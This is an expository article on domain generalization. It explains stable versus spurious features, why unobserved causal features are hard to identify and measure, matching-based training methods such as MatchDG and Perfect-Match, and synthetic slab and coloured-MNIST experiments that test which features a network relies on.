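# Measuring Whether a Model Has Learned Stable Features When Those Features Are Unobserved

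## Stable features, spurious features and what it means to measure them

Domain generalization is the study of how to train a machine learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source absent from training. Researchers call each source, or each condition under which data arose, a domain. Examples include a hospital, a camera, a country or the angle at which an object appears. In domain adaptation, a related field, the developer uses some data from the new domain to adjust the model. Domain generalization allows no such adjustment, so the model must learn everything it needs from the training domains.

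Ordinary training does not ensure that a model learns stable features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about classifying photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so a network can reduce its training error by classifying the background, and it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. Keeping data from different sources separate helps expose this shortcut. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies, and a link that varies between known domains may well change again in a new one. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which discards the information about which source each example came from.

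### Digits with a colour and an angle

A standard small version of the problem uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) vary both the angle and the colour of the digits. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*.

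Nguyen and colleagues set the task of telling the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They flip a quarter of the labels at random, so even someone who reads every digit perfectly gets the label right only 75% of the time. Each domain has a rotation angle, applied to all its digits, and a number p. They colour each digit according to its label, say red for one label and green for the other, then swap the colour with probability p.

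Suppose there are two training domains of equal size, one at 45 degrees with p = 0.1 and one at 90 degrees with p = 0.2. A rule based on colour is right on 90% of the images in the first and 80% in the second, or 85% overall. A rule based on shape is right on 75% in both. Anyone who looks only at the pooled training data will prefer the colour rule. But in a new domain with p = 0.9, the colour rule's accuracy drops to 10%, while the shape rule's stays at 75%.

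### Features, objects and matched pairs

A feature is a property of the input, such as the shape of the digit or its colour. A representation is the vector of numbers, often written Φ(x), that the model computes from an input x before its final prediction. Measuring whether a model has learned a feature means measuring how its representation relates to that feature.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls a feature S stable if P(Y | S), the distribution of the label Y given S, is the same in every domain. Shape is stable because a 3 has the label "0 to 4" with probability 0.75 in every domain. The probability that a red digit has the label associated with red, however, is 0.9 in one training domain and 0.8 in the other, so colour is not stable. A feature is spurious if, like colour, it predicts the label in the training domains through a relation that can change in other domains.

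Read literally, the definition also counts uninformative features as stable. The angle of a digit is unrelated to its label in every domain, so P(Y | angle) is the same everywhere and the angle is trivially stable. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* therefore also requires a stable feature to be informative about the label. The angle can still cause errors because it changes a shape's pixels, and a model that recognizes a 3 at 45 and 90 degrees may not recognize it upright. So a model can fall short on the digits either by relying on colour or by learning a version of shape that holds only at the training angles.

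A developer can check the condition "does not depend on the domain" only for the domains at hand. If both training domains had used p = 0.1, colour would have met this condition. Calling a feature stable is therefore always partly a claim about data that nobody has collected yet. Nguyen and colleagues also question the assumption that useful features are stable across all domains, and propose that some are stable only within groups of domains.

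The literature calls a stable feature causal when it is taken to determine the label, as shape does when people label a digit by looking at it. Shape is also a latent feature, because it forms the image but the dataset does not record it. MNIST records which digit each image shows, but that is coarser than shape, since sevens with and without a bar fall in the same class.

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) uses objects to describe such differences within a class. An object is the underlying thing that an input shows, such as one particular handwritten seven or one person photographed from several viewpoints. A class contains many objects, and an object can give rise to many images. Two images from different domains that show the same object form a matched pair. For example, the same barred seven might appear once in red at 45 degrees and once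 in green at 90 degrees. The two images share exactly the same shape, even though nobody has written down what that shape is.

### No column of true values

A model's predicted labels can be checked by counting how many match the true labels in the dataset. A feature such as shape is harder to check because the dataset doesn't record its true values. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, call the measurement of stable features "a fundamentally difficult question" for two reasons. The true stable features for a given task are usually unknown, and even when people can name one, such as the shape of a digit, it is typically a high-level property that a model must itself learn from pixels. Mahajan et al. therefore measured stable features only on data whose construction they controlled, and left their chest X-rays,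 for which they had no reasonable measure, to future work.

The second reason is harder to overcome than it may seem, because any program used to measure shape and fill in the missing column would be another learned model, open to the same doubt. Its output might follow shape, or it might follow something that happened to accompany shape in its training images. Even a complete column would not settle whether Φ has learned shape, because no coordinate of Φ(x) is labelled "shape". Mahajan and colleagues point out in their paper on matching that many different representations, such as linear transformations of one another, serve the same prediction equally well.

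Spurious features are often easier to observe than stable ones. The builder of the data set chose the angle and colour of the digits, and Kaur and colleagues note that people collecting real data often record such attributes, for example the hospital an X-ray came from. Researchers can therefore often test for colour when they cannot test for shape. The conclusions they can draw about shape from such a test depend on the question they are asking.

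### Encoded, used, and the only thing used

"Has the model learned shape?" can mean at least three things: that the representation encodes shape, so that someone could recover the shape from Φ(x); that the model uses shape, so that its output changes when only the shape changes; or that the model uses only shape.

The usual test for encoding is a probe, a small separate model that a researcher trains to predict the property from the representation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) stress that a probe's success shows that the information can be extracted but gives no evidence on whether the model uses it. To study whether it does, they remove the property from the representation and see how the model's predictions change.

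Four imaginary models for the coloured digits show how the answers come apart.

| What the model does | Encodes shape? | Uses shape? | Uses only shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its representation holds colour and nothing else | No | No | No |
| Its representation holds shape and colour, and its final layer ignores shape | Yes | No | No |
| Its representation holds shape and colour, and its final layer weighs both | Yes | Yes | No |
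| Its representation holds shape and colour, and its final layer ignores colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model that weighs both is no contrivance. It is what ideal training on the pooled data would produce. In the two training domains above, colour points to the right label 85% of the time and shape 75%, and, given the label, the two err independently. Assuming equally common labels, the best estimate combines them by Bayes' rule. When shape and colour agree, the label they point to has probability

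0.85 × 0.75 / (0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94.

When they disagree, the label that colour points to has probability

0.85 × 0.25 / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 0.65.

Changing the shape thus moves the model's confidence from 94% to 65%, so the model uses shape a good deal. But its confidence never falls below one half, so its final answer always follows colour. On every image, in every domain, it gives the same answer as an ideal model that uses only colour. The two models therefore have the same accuracy whatever value p takes in the new domain, even though the first has learned shape in two of the three senses and the colour-only model has learned it in none.

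The model that ignores colour uses only shape, although a probe would easily find colour in its representation. Repainting the digits would not change any of its current predictions, but someone who later retrains the final layer on new data could make its predictions depend on colour. Whether a feature counts as used therefore depends on what it is used for, which need not be the current output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), for instance, applies the distinction between present and used features to how a network will respond to further training.

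The three questions also differ in how much work they take to answer. The natural test of whether a model uses a feature is an intervention, which sets that feature to a chosen value and leaves the others alone. This is simple for colour, because the digit can be repainted. It is harder for shape, because replacing a 3 with an 8 also changes the amount of ink and where it lies. One clean intervention that changes the output is still enough to show that the model uses a feature, but no single intervention can show that it uses nothing else. A model whose output stays the same when the digit is repainted may still depend on stroke width, the digit's position in the frame, or some trace of the scanner that nobody has thought to vary.

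### Why a deployer would want to know

Installing a model in a new hospital is like facing a new value of p. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a 2018 case in which networks trained to recognize pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens visible in the chest X-rays. Such a token can be an excellent predictor as long as the patients come from the hospitals in the training data, so accuracy measured at those hospitals may not reveal that the model would do worse at a new one.

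The three questions also point to different repairs. If the representation encodes the stable feature but the final layer does not use it, the deployer may only need to retrain that layer on a small set of examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold, as Kirichenko and colleagues propose. If the representation does not encode the feature, retraining the final layer will not help, and the model needs different data or different training. Often the deployer cannot retrain anything and can only decide whether to trust the model. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) argues for auditing finished models because they are increasingly used at sites, on populations and in periods unlike those they were trained on.

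Spurious features are sometimes worth using. Colour, for example, carries real information in any domain where p is far from one half. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* is about using such features safely by adapting how they are used in each new domain. This also requires knowing which of the model's features are stable and which are spurious.

### The training methods

Six training methods recur in the experiments on stable features.

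- ERM (empirical risk minimization) is ordinary training: it minimizes the average error over the pooled data and takes no account of which domain an example came from.
- IRM (invariant risk minimization), due to Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every training domain.
- CSD (common-specific decomposition), which Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, introduced, splits the weights of the final layer into a part common to all domains and a part specific to each, and discards the specific part after training.
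- Random-Match draws together the representations of randomly paired images that have the same class and come from different domains, an idea that goes back to Motiian, Piccirilli and colleagues (2017), in *Unified Deep Supervised Domain Adaptation and Generalization*.
- MatchDG, from the matching paper by Mahajan and colleagues, first learns which images of the same class probably have similar causal features, and then draws those together.
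- Perfect-Match draws together true matched pairs.

The last three methods all minimize the classification error plus λ times the sum of the distances between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) over all chosen pairs (x, x′), where λ sets the weight of the matching term. They differ in how the pairs are chosen. Random-Match may pair a barred seven at 45 degrees with a plain one at 90, which pushes the model to ignore a real difference in shape as well as the difference in angle. Perfect-Match avoids this because its paired images differ only in what the domain has changed. It is an oracle, a reference method that needs information unavailable in practice. A researcher who has rotated the digits knows the true pairs, but X-rays of different patients in different hospitals contain none.

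## What theory says data can reveal about unobserved features

Mahajan and colleagues prove in their paper on matching that data would be compatible with more than one choice of stable feature even if a researcher had unlimited images, knew which object each one showed, and could put any object into any domain. The chest X-rays meet none of these conditions. The stable feature is therefore not identifiable. A latent feature is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data allows only one version of it, or only versions that differ by a stated relabelling. Whether a feature is identifiable depends on how the data arose, so the theory starts from a model of that process.

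### How an image and its label arise

Mahajan and colleagues use a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and chance.

| Equation | What it describes |
|---|---|
| o = g_o(y_true, ε_o, ε_od) | The intended class and chance produce an object, such as one handwritten seven |
| x_c = g_c(o) | The object determines its causal features, such as its shape |
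| x_a = g_a(d, o, ε_a) | The domain d, the object and chance produce the other features, such as colour and angle |
| x = g_x(x_c, x_a, ε_x) | Both sets of features, and chance, produce the pixels |
| y = h(x_c, ε_y) | An annotator assigns the label from the causal features alone, with occasional errors |

Each ε stands for chance influences. Only ε_od is correlated with the domain, so the mix of objects can differ between domains even within a class. For example, writers in one country may cross their sevens more often than writers in another. Researchers disagree about whether the class causes the features or the features cause the label, so the model includes both directions by using two labels. A writer intends a seven (y_true) and draws it, and later an annotator looks at the shape and records a label (y).

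The domain d appears in the equation for x_a but not in the equations for x_c and y. Once x_c is known, the domain therefore gives no further information about the label. This makes x_c a stable feature, and the best classifier across all domains is a function of x_c alone. Changing the domain is an intervention that alters colour and angle but not the object or its shape. Recovering x_c from the pixels is the difficult part.

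### Different stable features, identical data

The negative result is Proposition 2 of the paper. Nobody observes x_c, so its equation can be substituted into the equations for the image and the label:

y = h(g_c(o), ε_y)

x = g_x(g_c(o), g_a(d, o, ε_a), ε_x)

The data cannot determine the causal feature, because the function that defines it, g_c, appears only inside h and g_x, which are also unknown. One can replace g_c with a different function and adjust h and g_x so that every object keeps its label and its image in each domain. The two versions then agree on everything a researcher could observe. This includes the results of every intervention that sets the domain d, because d enters both versions in the same way.

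Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with an object that is a single number o, a label y = o and an "image" x = o + o·d. The causal feature could be o, which the annotator copies, or it could equally be o³, with an annotator who takes the cube root. For o = 2 and d = 3, both versions give y = 2 and x = 8. Any other invertible function of o would also work.

This ambiguity is harmless. A representation that outputs o³ is as useful to a classifier as one that outputs o, because later layers can undo the cube. The worked example in the proof covers only this kind of relabelling, but the same substitution also permits worse ambiguities.

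Suppose a model must tell ones from sevens, and every writer in the training data crosses their sevens and draws a one as a single line. A seven then differs from a one in two attributes, the stroke at the top and the bar in the middle. The domains are colours and angles.

| Object | Top stroke | Middle bar | Label if the top stroke is causal | Label if the bar is causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, in the training data | No | No | 1 | 1 |
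| Crossed seven, in the training data | Yes | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Plain seven, arriving later | Yes | No | 7 | 1 |

In one version of the causal model, x_c is the top stroke and the bar belongs to x_a, which the equations allow because g_a may depend on the object. In the other version, x_c is the bar and the top stroke belongs to x_a. Both versions produce the same images and labels for every training object in every colour and at every angle, and they differ only on the plain seven. More colours and angles would not help distinguish them, because recolouring or rotating a crossed seven leaves both strokes in place. Erasing the bar and asking the annotator which digit remains would help, because this changes the object itself.

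Within the training data, each stroke is an invertible function of the other, just as o³ is of o. The two cases differ on objects nobody has seen yet, because the cube remains invertible for every number, while the correspondence between the strokes fails at the first plain seven. A developer therefore cannot tell from the observed data which kind of ambiguity they face.

Even a true relabelling is harmless only for some purposes. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats a learned representation as a measurement of latent variables. An invertible but nonlinear relabelling does no harm if the latent variable is a confounder, a common cause that the analyst only wants to adjust for. It distorts an estimate of an average treatment effect if the outcome is latent, because the size of an average difference depends on the scale. The paper also proposes a score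 based on statistical tests of whether each part of the representation depends only on the latent variables it is supposed to measure. Computing the score requires samples of the true latent variables, so it can't be used directly when those are unobserved.

### Why comparing domains is a misleading test

A developer who cannot observe x_c might try to test for its main property, which is that it does not depend on the domain. The simplest test is whether Φ(x) has the same distribution in every domain. A refined test compares the distributions within each class, so that a model is not penalized because one domain contains more sevens. Both tests need only domain and class labels, which most data sets have, and many training methods enforce one of these two conditions.

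Mahajan and colleagues give a numerical example in which the wrong representation passes the refined test and the right one fails. Each input is two numbers, x₁ = x_c + α and x₂ = α, where α is a constant that depends on the domain. The label is positive when x_c is at least zero. Within each class, x_c is spread evenly over a range that differs between the training domains.

| | Training domain 1 (α = 1) | Training domain 2 (α = 2) | Test domain (α = 0) |
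|---|---|---|---|
| x_c, positive class | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x_c, negative class | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| x₁, positive class | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁, negative class | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

The shift in α exactly cancels the shift in x_c, so x₁ has the same distribution in both training domains within each class and passes the test. A classifier that labels an example positive when x₁ is at least 1.5 classifies all the training data correctly. In the test domain it gets every negative right but only a quarter of the positives, for an accuracy of 62.5%. Thresholds that make no training errors lie between 1 and 2, and the best of them reaches only 75% in the test domain. The representation x₁ − x₂ equals x_c and gives 100% accuracy in all three domains, but it fails the test because x_c ranges from 1 to 3 among the positives of one training domain and from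 0 to 2 among those of the other.

Proposition 3 generalizes the example. In the causal model, objects may be correlated with the domain, and x_c depends on the object, so x_c is in general correlated with the domain too, even within a class. If people in one country cross their sevens and people in another do not, the true shape of a seven has a different distribution in each country, and a representation that captured shape faithfully would fail both tests.

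The refined test is better justified when the causal feature has the same distribution within each class in every domain. In that case, and if the labels have no errors, Proposition 1 states that a representation that meets the condition carries no information about the domain beyond what x_c carries. However, the proof infers independence from the structure of the causal graph, so it doesn't account for independence that arises because probabilities happen to match. Suppose that half the sevens in every domain have a bar, and that a representation contains a bit that is 1 for sevens with a bar in the first domain and 1 for sevens without a bar in the second. The bit is 1 for half the sevens in both domains, so it passes the test even though its meaning flips between domains. Mahajan and colleagues remark that a spurious feature can also meet the condition if the model slightly shifts the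 feature's distribution.

### What conditioning on the object repairs

The causal model does give one correct condition on a representation Φ. Because an object's x_c is the same in every domain, the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) must be zero for every matched pair. A constant representation would also meet this condition, so the objective must include the classification error, as it does in Perfect-Match.

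In the numerical example, an object with x_c = 1.5 appears as (2.5, 1) in the first domain and as (3.5, 2) in the second. The representation x₁ fails because its value changes from 2.5 to 3.5. A linear representation a·x₁ + b·x₂ changes by a + b between the domains, so it passes only if b = −a, which yields x_c up to a change of scale.

By Theorem 1, the representations that satisfy the matching condition include x_c. The theorem also establishes that, as the number of examples in each domain goes to infinity, minimizing the classification error plus the matching penalty yields the best possible classifier for some weight λ. The proof of this second claim rules out any Φ that depends on a feature x_a that the domain influences, because some matched pairs would differ in x_a and therefore in their representations, making the penalty nonzero. This leaves only functions of x_c. The relation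 between x_c and the label is the same in every domain, so the classifier with the lowest error among these functions is also the same, regardless of how much data each domain contributes.

The argument requires two assumptions. The first is that the expected label given the input minimizes the loss, as it does for squared error and cross-entropy. The second, more demanding assumption is that the object and the domain together do not determine x_a. For instance, the same patient in the same hospital should stand a little differently from one X-ray to the next.

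Rotated digits break this assumption if every image in a domain turns by exactly the same angle. Mahajan and colleagues note that with training domains at 0 and 45 degrees, a network can memorize how to turn the 45-degree images back. Its matched pairs then agree perfectly, but it fails at any other angle. They conjecture that limits on model size discourage such solutions, and that with many training angles a single general rule becomes simpler than a separate rule for each angle. Their numerical example has the same problem. A nonlinear model could subtract 1 from x₁ whenever x₂ is 1 and subtract 2 whenever x₂ is 2, which satisfies everything in training but doesn't determine what the model does when x₂ = 0. Some variation in angle within each domain partly helps, but the penalty compares only existing images, so it doesn't constrain the network at angles far from those in training.

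Matching also fails to separate the top stroke of a crossed seven from its bar. Two images of the same seven share both strokes, so a representation that keeps only the bar incurs no penalty and makes no training errors.

### The same limit without labels or domains

These difficulties are a special case of an older problem. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, they can be recovered up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that with unrestricted mixing functions there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in nontrivial ways. Hyvärinen's *Publications* describes their 1999 journal article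 as showing that the solution is "highly non-unique" and proposing a restriction that makes it unique.

A simple construction shows how bad the problem is. Given any two observed quantities, such as the brightness of two pixels, we can replace the second with its percentile among all images that have the same value of the first. This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 whatever the first pixel's brightness, so the two are independent. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out, one could therefore declare any observed variable to be an original source.

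*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) extended the point to disentanglement, the aim of giving each underlying factor its own part of the representation. It proved that for any vector z of at least two independent latent factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. For example, if two factors are independent standard Gaussians, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent standard Gaussians, and each mixes both factors. A model that builds images from z and another that builds them from f(z) can therefore produce the same images with the same frequencies, and a representation that separates the first model's factors entangles those of the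 second.

More data cannot help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple method such as nearest neighbours converges on the right answer as the data grow. But the theorem covers arbitrary processes with independent factors, and real processes may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven data sets with known factors. The random seed and the settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without the true factors, so it is also hard to check whether a model has learned the latent features.

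### What pairs and interventions buy

Positive results add information about how observations relate to one another. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the latent variables into content c and style s. Each observation x comes with a second view x̃ that has exactly the same content and in which some of the style has changed. Given such pairs, they prove that a smooth encoder g recovers the content if it minimizes

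E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

provided that g has as many outputs as there are content variables. The first term is the average squared distance between the representations of the two views. The second, the entropy H, rewards the encoder for spreading its outputs out, which rules out a constant. An encoder that depended on style would give different outputs for some pairs. An encoder that depends only on content pays nothing for the first term, so it does best to keep all the content there is.

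The representation recovers the content block c up to an invertible function of the whole block, a property called block-identifiability. It contains all the content and nothing else, though the content may be scrambled within the block. This ambiguity is harmless for a classifier. The representation keeps more than Perfect-Match needs to, because the entropy term preserves whatever the two views share, whether or not it is relevant to the label.

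The theorem also assumes that the process that turns latent variables into images is smooth and invertible, that every style variable has some chance of changing, and that the latent variables have positive density almost everywhere in an open region. The last condition means that no latent variable can be an exact function of the others. The crossed sevens violate this condition, so the theorem does not apply to them and does not resolve their ambiguity.

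von Kügelgen and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data with five content and five style variables. A regression recovered the content from the representation almost perfectly in every setting, with an R², the share of variance explained, of 0.98 or more. The R² for style was at most 0.07 when all the latent variables were independent, 0.37 when variables were correlated within each block, and 0.80 when style also depended on content. In that last setting a probe can read much of the style from a representation that, according to the theorem, holds only content, because content itself predicts style.

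They then rendered images of seven kinds of three-dimensional object. When they made the second view by changing the hues in the renderer, a simple classifier predicted the object's class from the learned representation with a score of 1.00. When they instead distorted the colours of the finished image, as developers do in practice, the score was 0.42. Small random crops alone gave 0.14, no better than guessing among seven classes, but crops and colour distortion together gave 1.00. They conclude that it can be difficult to design image changes that leave chosen latent factors unchanged.

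Exact pairs are one of several kinds of shared structure that suffice for identification. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) show in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that 30 published identification results follow from one theorem. The theorem requires that some property of a block of latent variables be the same across a known set of observations, and that the encoder preserve both that property and all the information in the block. The property can be the block's exact value, as in matched pairs, or its distribution. For example, an intervention on one variable does not change the distribution of any variable it does not influence. These conditions block-identify the variables that share the property. Variables that share no such property are generally not identifiable, but they can be if they are independent of the shared block and the encoder is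 invertible.

Yao and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the invariance has to come from a real causal intervention. They took three variables in a chain, z₁ → z₂ → z₃, gave z₂ a new distribution, and removed its links to z₁ and z₃ while keeping the distribution of z₃ unchanged. No physical intervention would do this, because changing z₂ should also change z₃. The encoder still recovered z₁ and z₃ with R² of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for z₂. Invariance was therefore enough to recover these variables, even though no real causal intervention produced it.

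Domain generalization fits the scheme less well. Its shared property is the risk, meaning the expected error of the best classifier built on the stable features, and Yao and colleagues say only that their theorem "could provide theoretical insights" for such methods. One condition of the theorem is that any function that depends on a varying feature breaks the invariance. Equal risk does not always meet this condition. On the coloured digits, for example, a colour classifier has the same risk in any two domains with the same p.

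### How many domains, and how much computation

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how different the domains must be. It considers d-dimensional Gaussian inputs in which a k-dimensional part has a stable relation to the label and the rest is spurious. A quantity γ measures how much the spurious part shifts between domains. In one version of the problem, the strength of the relation between the spurious features and the label can differ by domain. If it is the same in every domain, the stable part cannot be identified from a sample of any size.

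A large γ doesn't guarantee identifiability either, because the domains might all differ in the same direction and leave other spurious directions unchanged. The stable features are identifiable if the differences between domains cover every spurious direction, except in certain cases where effects cancel exactly. With d features, k of them stable, this takes at least d − k + 1 domains, or 17 when d = 20 and k = 4. Fewer can suffice if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. Under further regularity assumptions, the sample needed from each domain is proportional to k(d − k)/(mγ²), where m is the number of domains. Doubling γ therefore cuts the sample needed per domain to a quarter, while doubling the number of domains at the same γ halves it.

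A stable feature can be identifiable but infeasible to find, so a training method's failure does not prove that the data lacked the information. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single stable direction and as few as two domains. A search over a fine grid of all directions finds the stable one from a moderate sample, but its running time grows exponentially. Any fast algorithm that succeeded on the same sample could also be used to recover a hidden predictive direction that involves only a few of many variables, which they assume is hard. Related problems in the theory of computation motivate this assumption but do not imply it. The result also concerns the worst case, and they list structures that make the task tractable, such as spurious features whose correlation with the label visibly changes between domains.

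### What the assumptions ask of real data

Matched pairs require the same object in two domains with its stable features unchanged. Two X-rays of a patient taken a week apart at different hospitals are a doubtful match, because the pneumonia may have changed. Developers can produce pairs by rotating or recolouring an image, but these vary only what the developer thought to vary. A hospital's metal token in the original image also appears in the recoloured copy, so it counts as content and the theorem guarantees that the encoder keeps it.

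MatchDG avoids the need for true pairs by assuming that two inputs of the same class are closer in their causal features than two inputs of different classes. The numerical example above violates this assumption, since a positive with x_c = 0.1 is much closer to a negative at −0.1 than to a positive at 2. Borderline cases of a disease would violate it too.

To separate attributes that otherwise always occur together, the data must contain exceptions such as the plain seven. A developer can look for exceptions only to coincidences that someone has noticed. Using a single data set does not avoid the problem. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2022) work without multiple domains and call a representation non-spurious if its features are sufficient causes of the label, so that switching on the "dog face" in a picture would make an annotator label it a dog. They stress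 that this definition does not by itself provide a measurement, because it refers to pictures that nobody has taken. Estimating whether a representation meets the definition requires extra conditions, which are hard to satisfy with images because so many pixels vary together.

Invertibility means that the latent variables can be recovered from the image. It fails when a raised arm hides part of a face or a scan is too coarse to show a small lesion. Mahajan and colleagues need a weaker form of this assumption, that the pixels determine x_c, because otherwise no function of the pixels could equal x_c.

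Results that rely on several domains hold only if we know what the domains have in common. Hospitals can differ in their scanners, their patients and the doctors who write the labels, all at the same time. If one hospital's doctors call a faint shadow pneumonia and another's do not, the relation between x_c and the label is unstable, and the causal model no longer applies. Domains are also scarce. Mahajan and colleagues had chest X-rays from three sources and held one out for testing. In the linear model of Zhou and colleagues, the difference between the remaining two can expose only one spurious direction.

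Most of these assumptions concern unrecorded variables, so a developer cannot confirm them by inspecting the data set. Researchers can, however, generate data whose latent features they set themselves, in a simulation or with real equipment, and use it to test whether a method works when the assumptions hold and how it fails when they do not.

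## Experiments on synthetic data where every feature is known

Someone who writes the program that generates a data set knows the value of every feature in every example, including the stable one. They can also change one feature at a time and run a trained model on the result. The average change in the output over many examples measures how much the model relies on that feature. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data used this way a probe, and notes that researchers use synthetic data far more often for training than for probing.

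The designer also decides how well each feature predicts the label and how hard it is to learn. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), for example, one synthetic data set represents each feature as a string of bits, and the feature's value depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. Making the stable string longer than the spurious one makes the stable feature harder to learn. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that constructed data is also popular because there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, and it is easier to say what the features are when someone has put them there.

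### One threshold against seven slabs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) introduced the slab data to study neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature allows. A linear feature needs one threshold, with positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other. A slab feature has alternating bands of positive and negative examples, so a classifier needs a threshold between each band and the next.

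In their paper on matching, Mahajan and colleagues turned this into a problem with domains. Each example has two features:

- The linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for a positive example and between −1 and −0.1 for a negative one. With probability p, however, the program ignores the label and draws the value from a narrow strip between −0.1 and 0.1. The value of p depends on the domain, and Mahajan and colleagues treat this feature as spurious.
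- The slab feature lies in one of seven bands between −1 and 1, which alternate between negative and positive. In every domain, one example in ten has a label that contradicts its band. This is the stable feature.

The two training domains have p = 0 and p = 0.1, with 1,000 examples each. Assuming the two classes are equally common, these rules determine the best accuracy a model can reach using either feature alone or both.

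| Domain | p | Linear feature only | Slab feature only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 0 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Second training domain | 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Mild shift | 0.2 | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Large shift | 0.9 | 55% | 90% | 91% |
| Linear feature uninformative | 1.0 | 50% | 90% | 90% |

The best model uses the linear feature outside the strip and the slab feature inside it. Only about 100 of the 2,000 training examples fall inside the strip, so a network that never learns the slab feature loses only two percentage points of training accuracy.

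The linear feature is spurious only in a loose sense. In every domain, a value above 0.1 means a positive label and a value in the strip is uninformative. The feature is therefore stable by the definition that uses P(Y | S), although its value is uninformative more often in some domains than in others. The colour of the digits in the earlier example is more misleading, because its relation to the label can reverse. The slab data mainly test whether a network learns a complicated feature when a simple one almost suffices.

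### Redrawing one feature

Shah and colleagues measure reliance with a randomized-feature AUC. To compute it for the linear feature:

1. Take a trained model and a set of labelled test examples.
2. Replace the linear feature of each example with a value drawn from that feature's overall distribution, without regard to the label. Shuffling the column of values among the examples does nearly the same thing. Leave the slab feature and the label alone.
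3. Score the altered examples with the model and compute the AUC. In its most common form, this is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

An AUC near 0.5 means that the model can no longer separate the classes, so its success depended entirely on the linear feature, while an unchanged AUC means that it did not need that feature. Shah and colleagues instead use the area under the precision–recall curve, which is also about 0.5 for an uninformative score when the classes are equally common.

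Suppose a is +1 or −1 depending on which class the linear feature indicates, b is defined the same way for the slab feature, and both always match the true class. The four models below each call an example positive when its score is above zero, and all of them classify the original data perfectly.

| Model's score | AUC, linear feature redrawn | Accuracy, linear feature redrawn | AUC, slab feature redrawn |
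|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| b | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 2a + b | 0.75 | 50% | 1 |
| a × (2 + b) | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |

After the redraw, the third model gives a positive example a score of 3 or −1 and a negative example a score of 1 or −3, each with equal probability. The positive example scores higher in three of the four combinations, which gives 0.75. Accuracy does not reveal this use of the slab feature because the sign of the score depends only on a.

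The fourth model uses the slab feature only to adjust its confidence, and you can't tell this from the numbers in its row. An AUC of 0.5 therefore does not prove that a model ignores all the other features. To catch such cases, Shah and colleagues also redraw those features and check that the distribution of the model's raw scores stays the same. The fourth model would fail this check, because positive examples that had always scored 3 would now sometimes score 1.

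Shah and colleagues' networks passed this stricter check for complete reliance on the simplest feature. In one experiment, a linear feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while each of 49 seven-slab features always did. The networks reached only about 95% accuracy on test data, and redrawing the linear feature reduced this to 50%. Without the linear feature, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100%. The same preference appeared with images that had a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or truck. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although a network trained on the vehicles alone could tell them apart with 95.4% accuracy.

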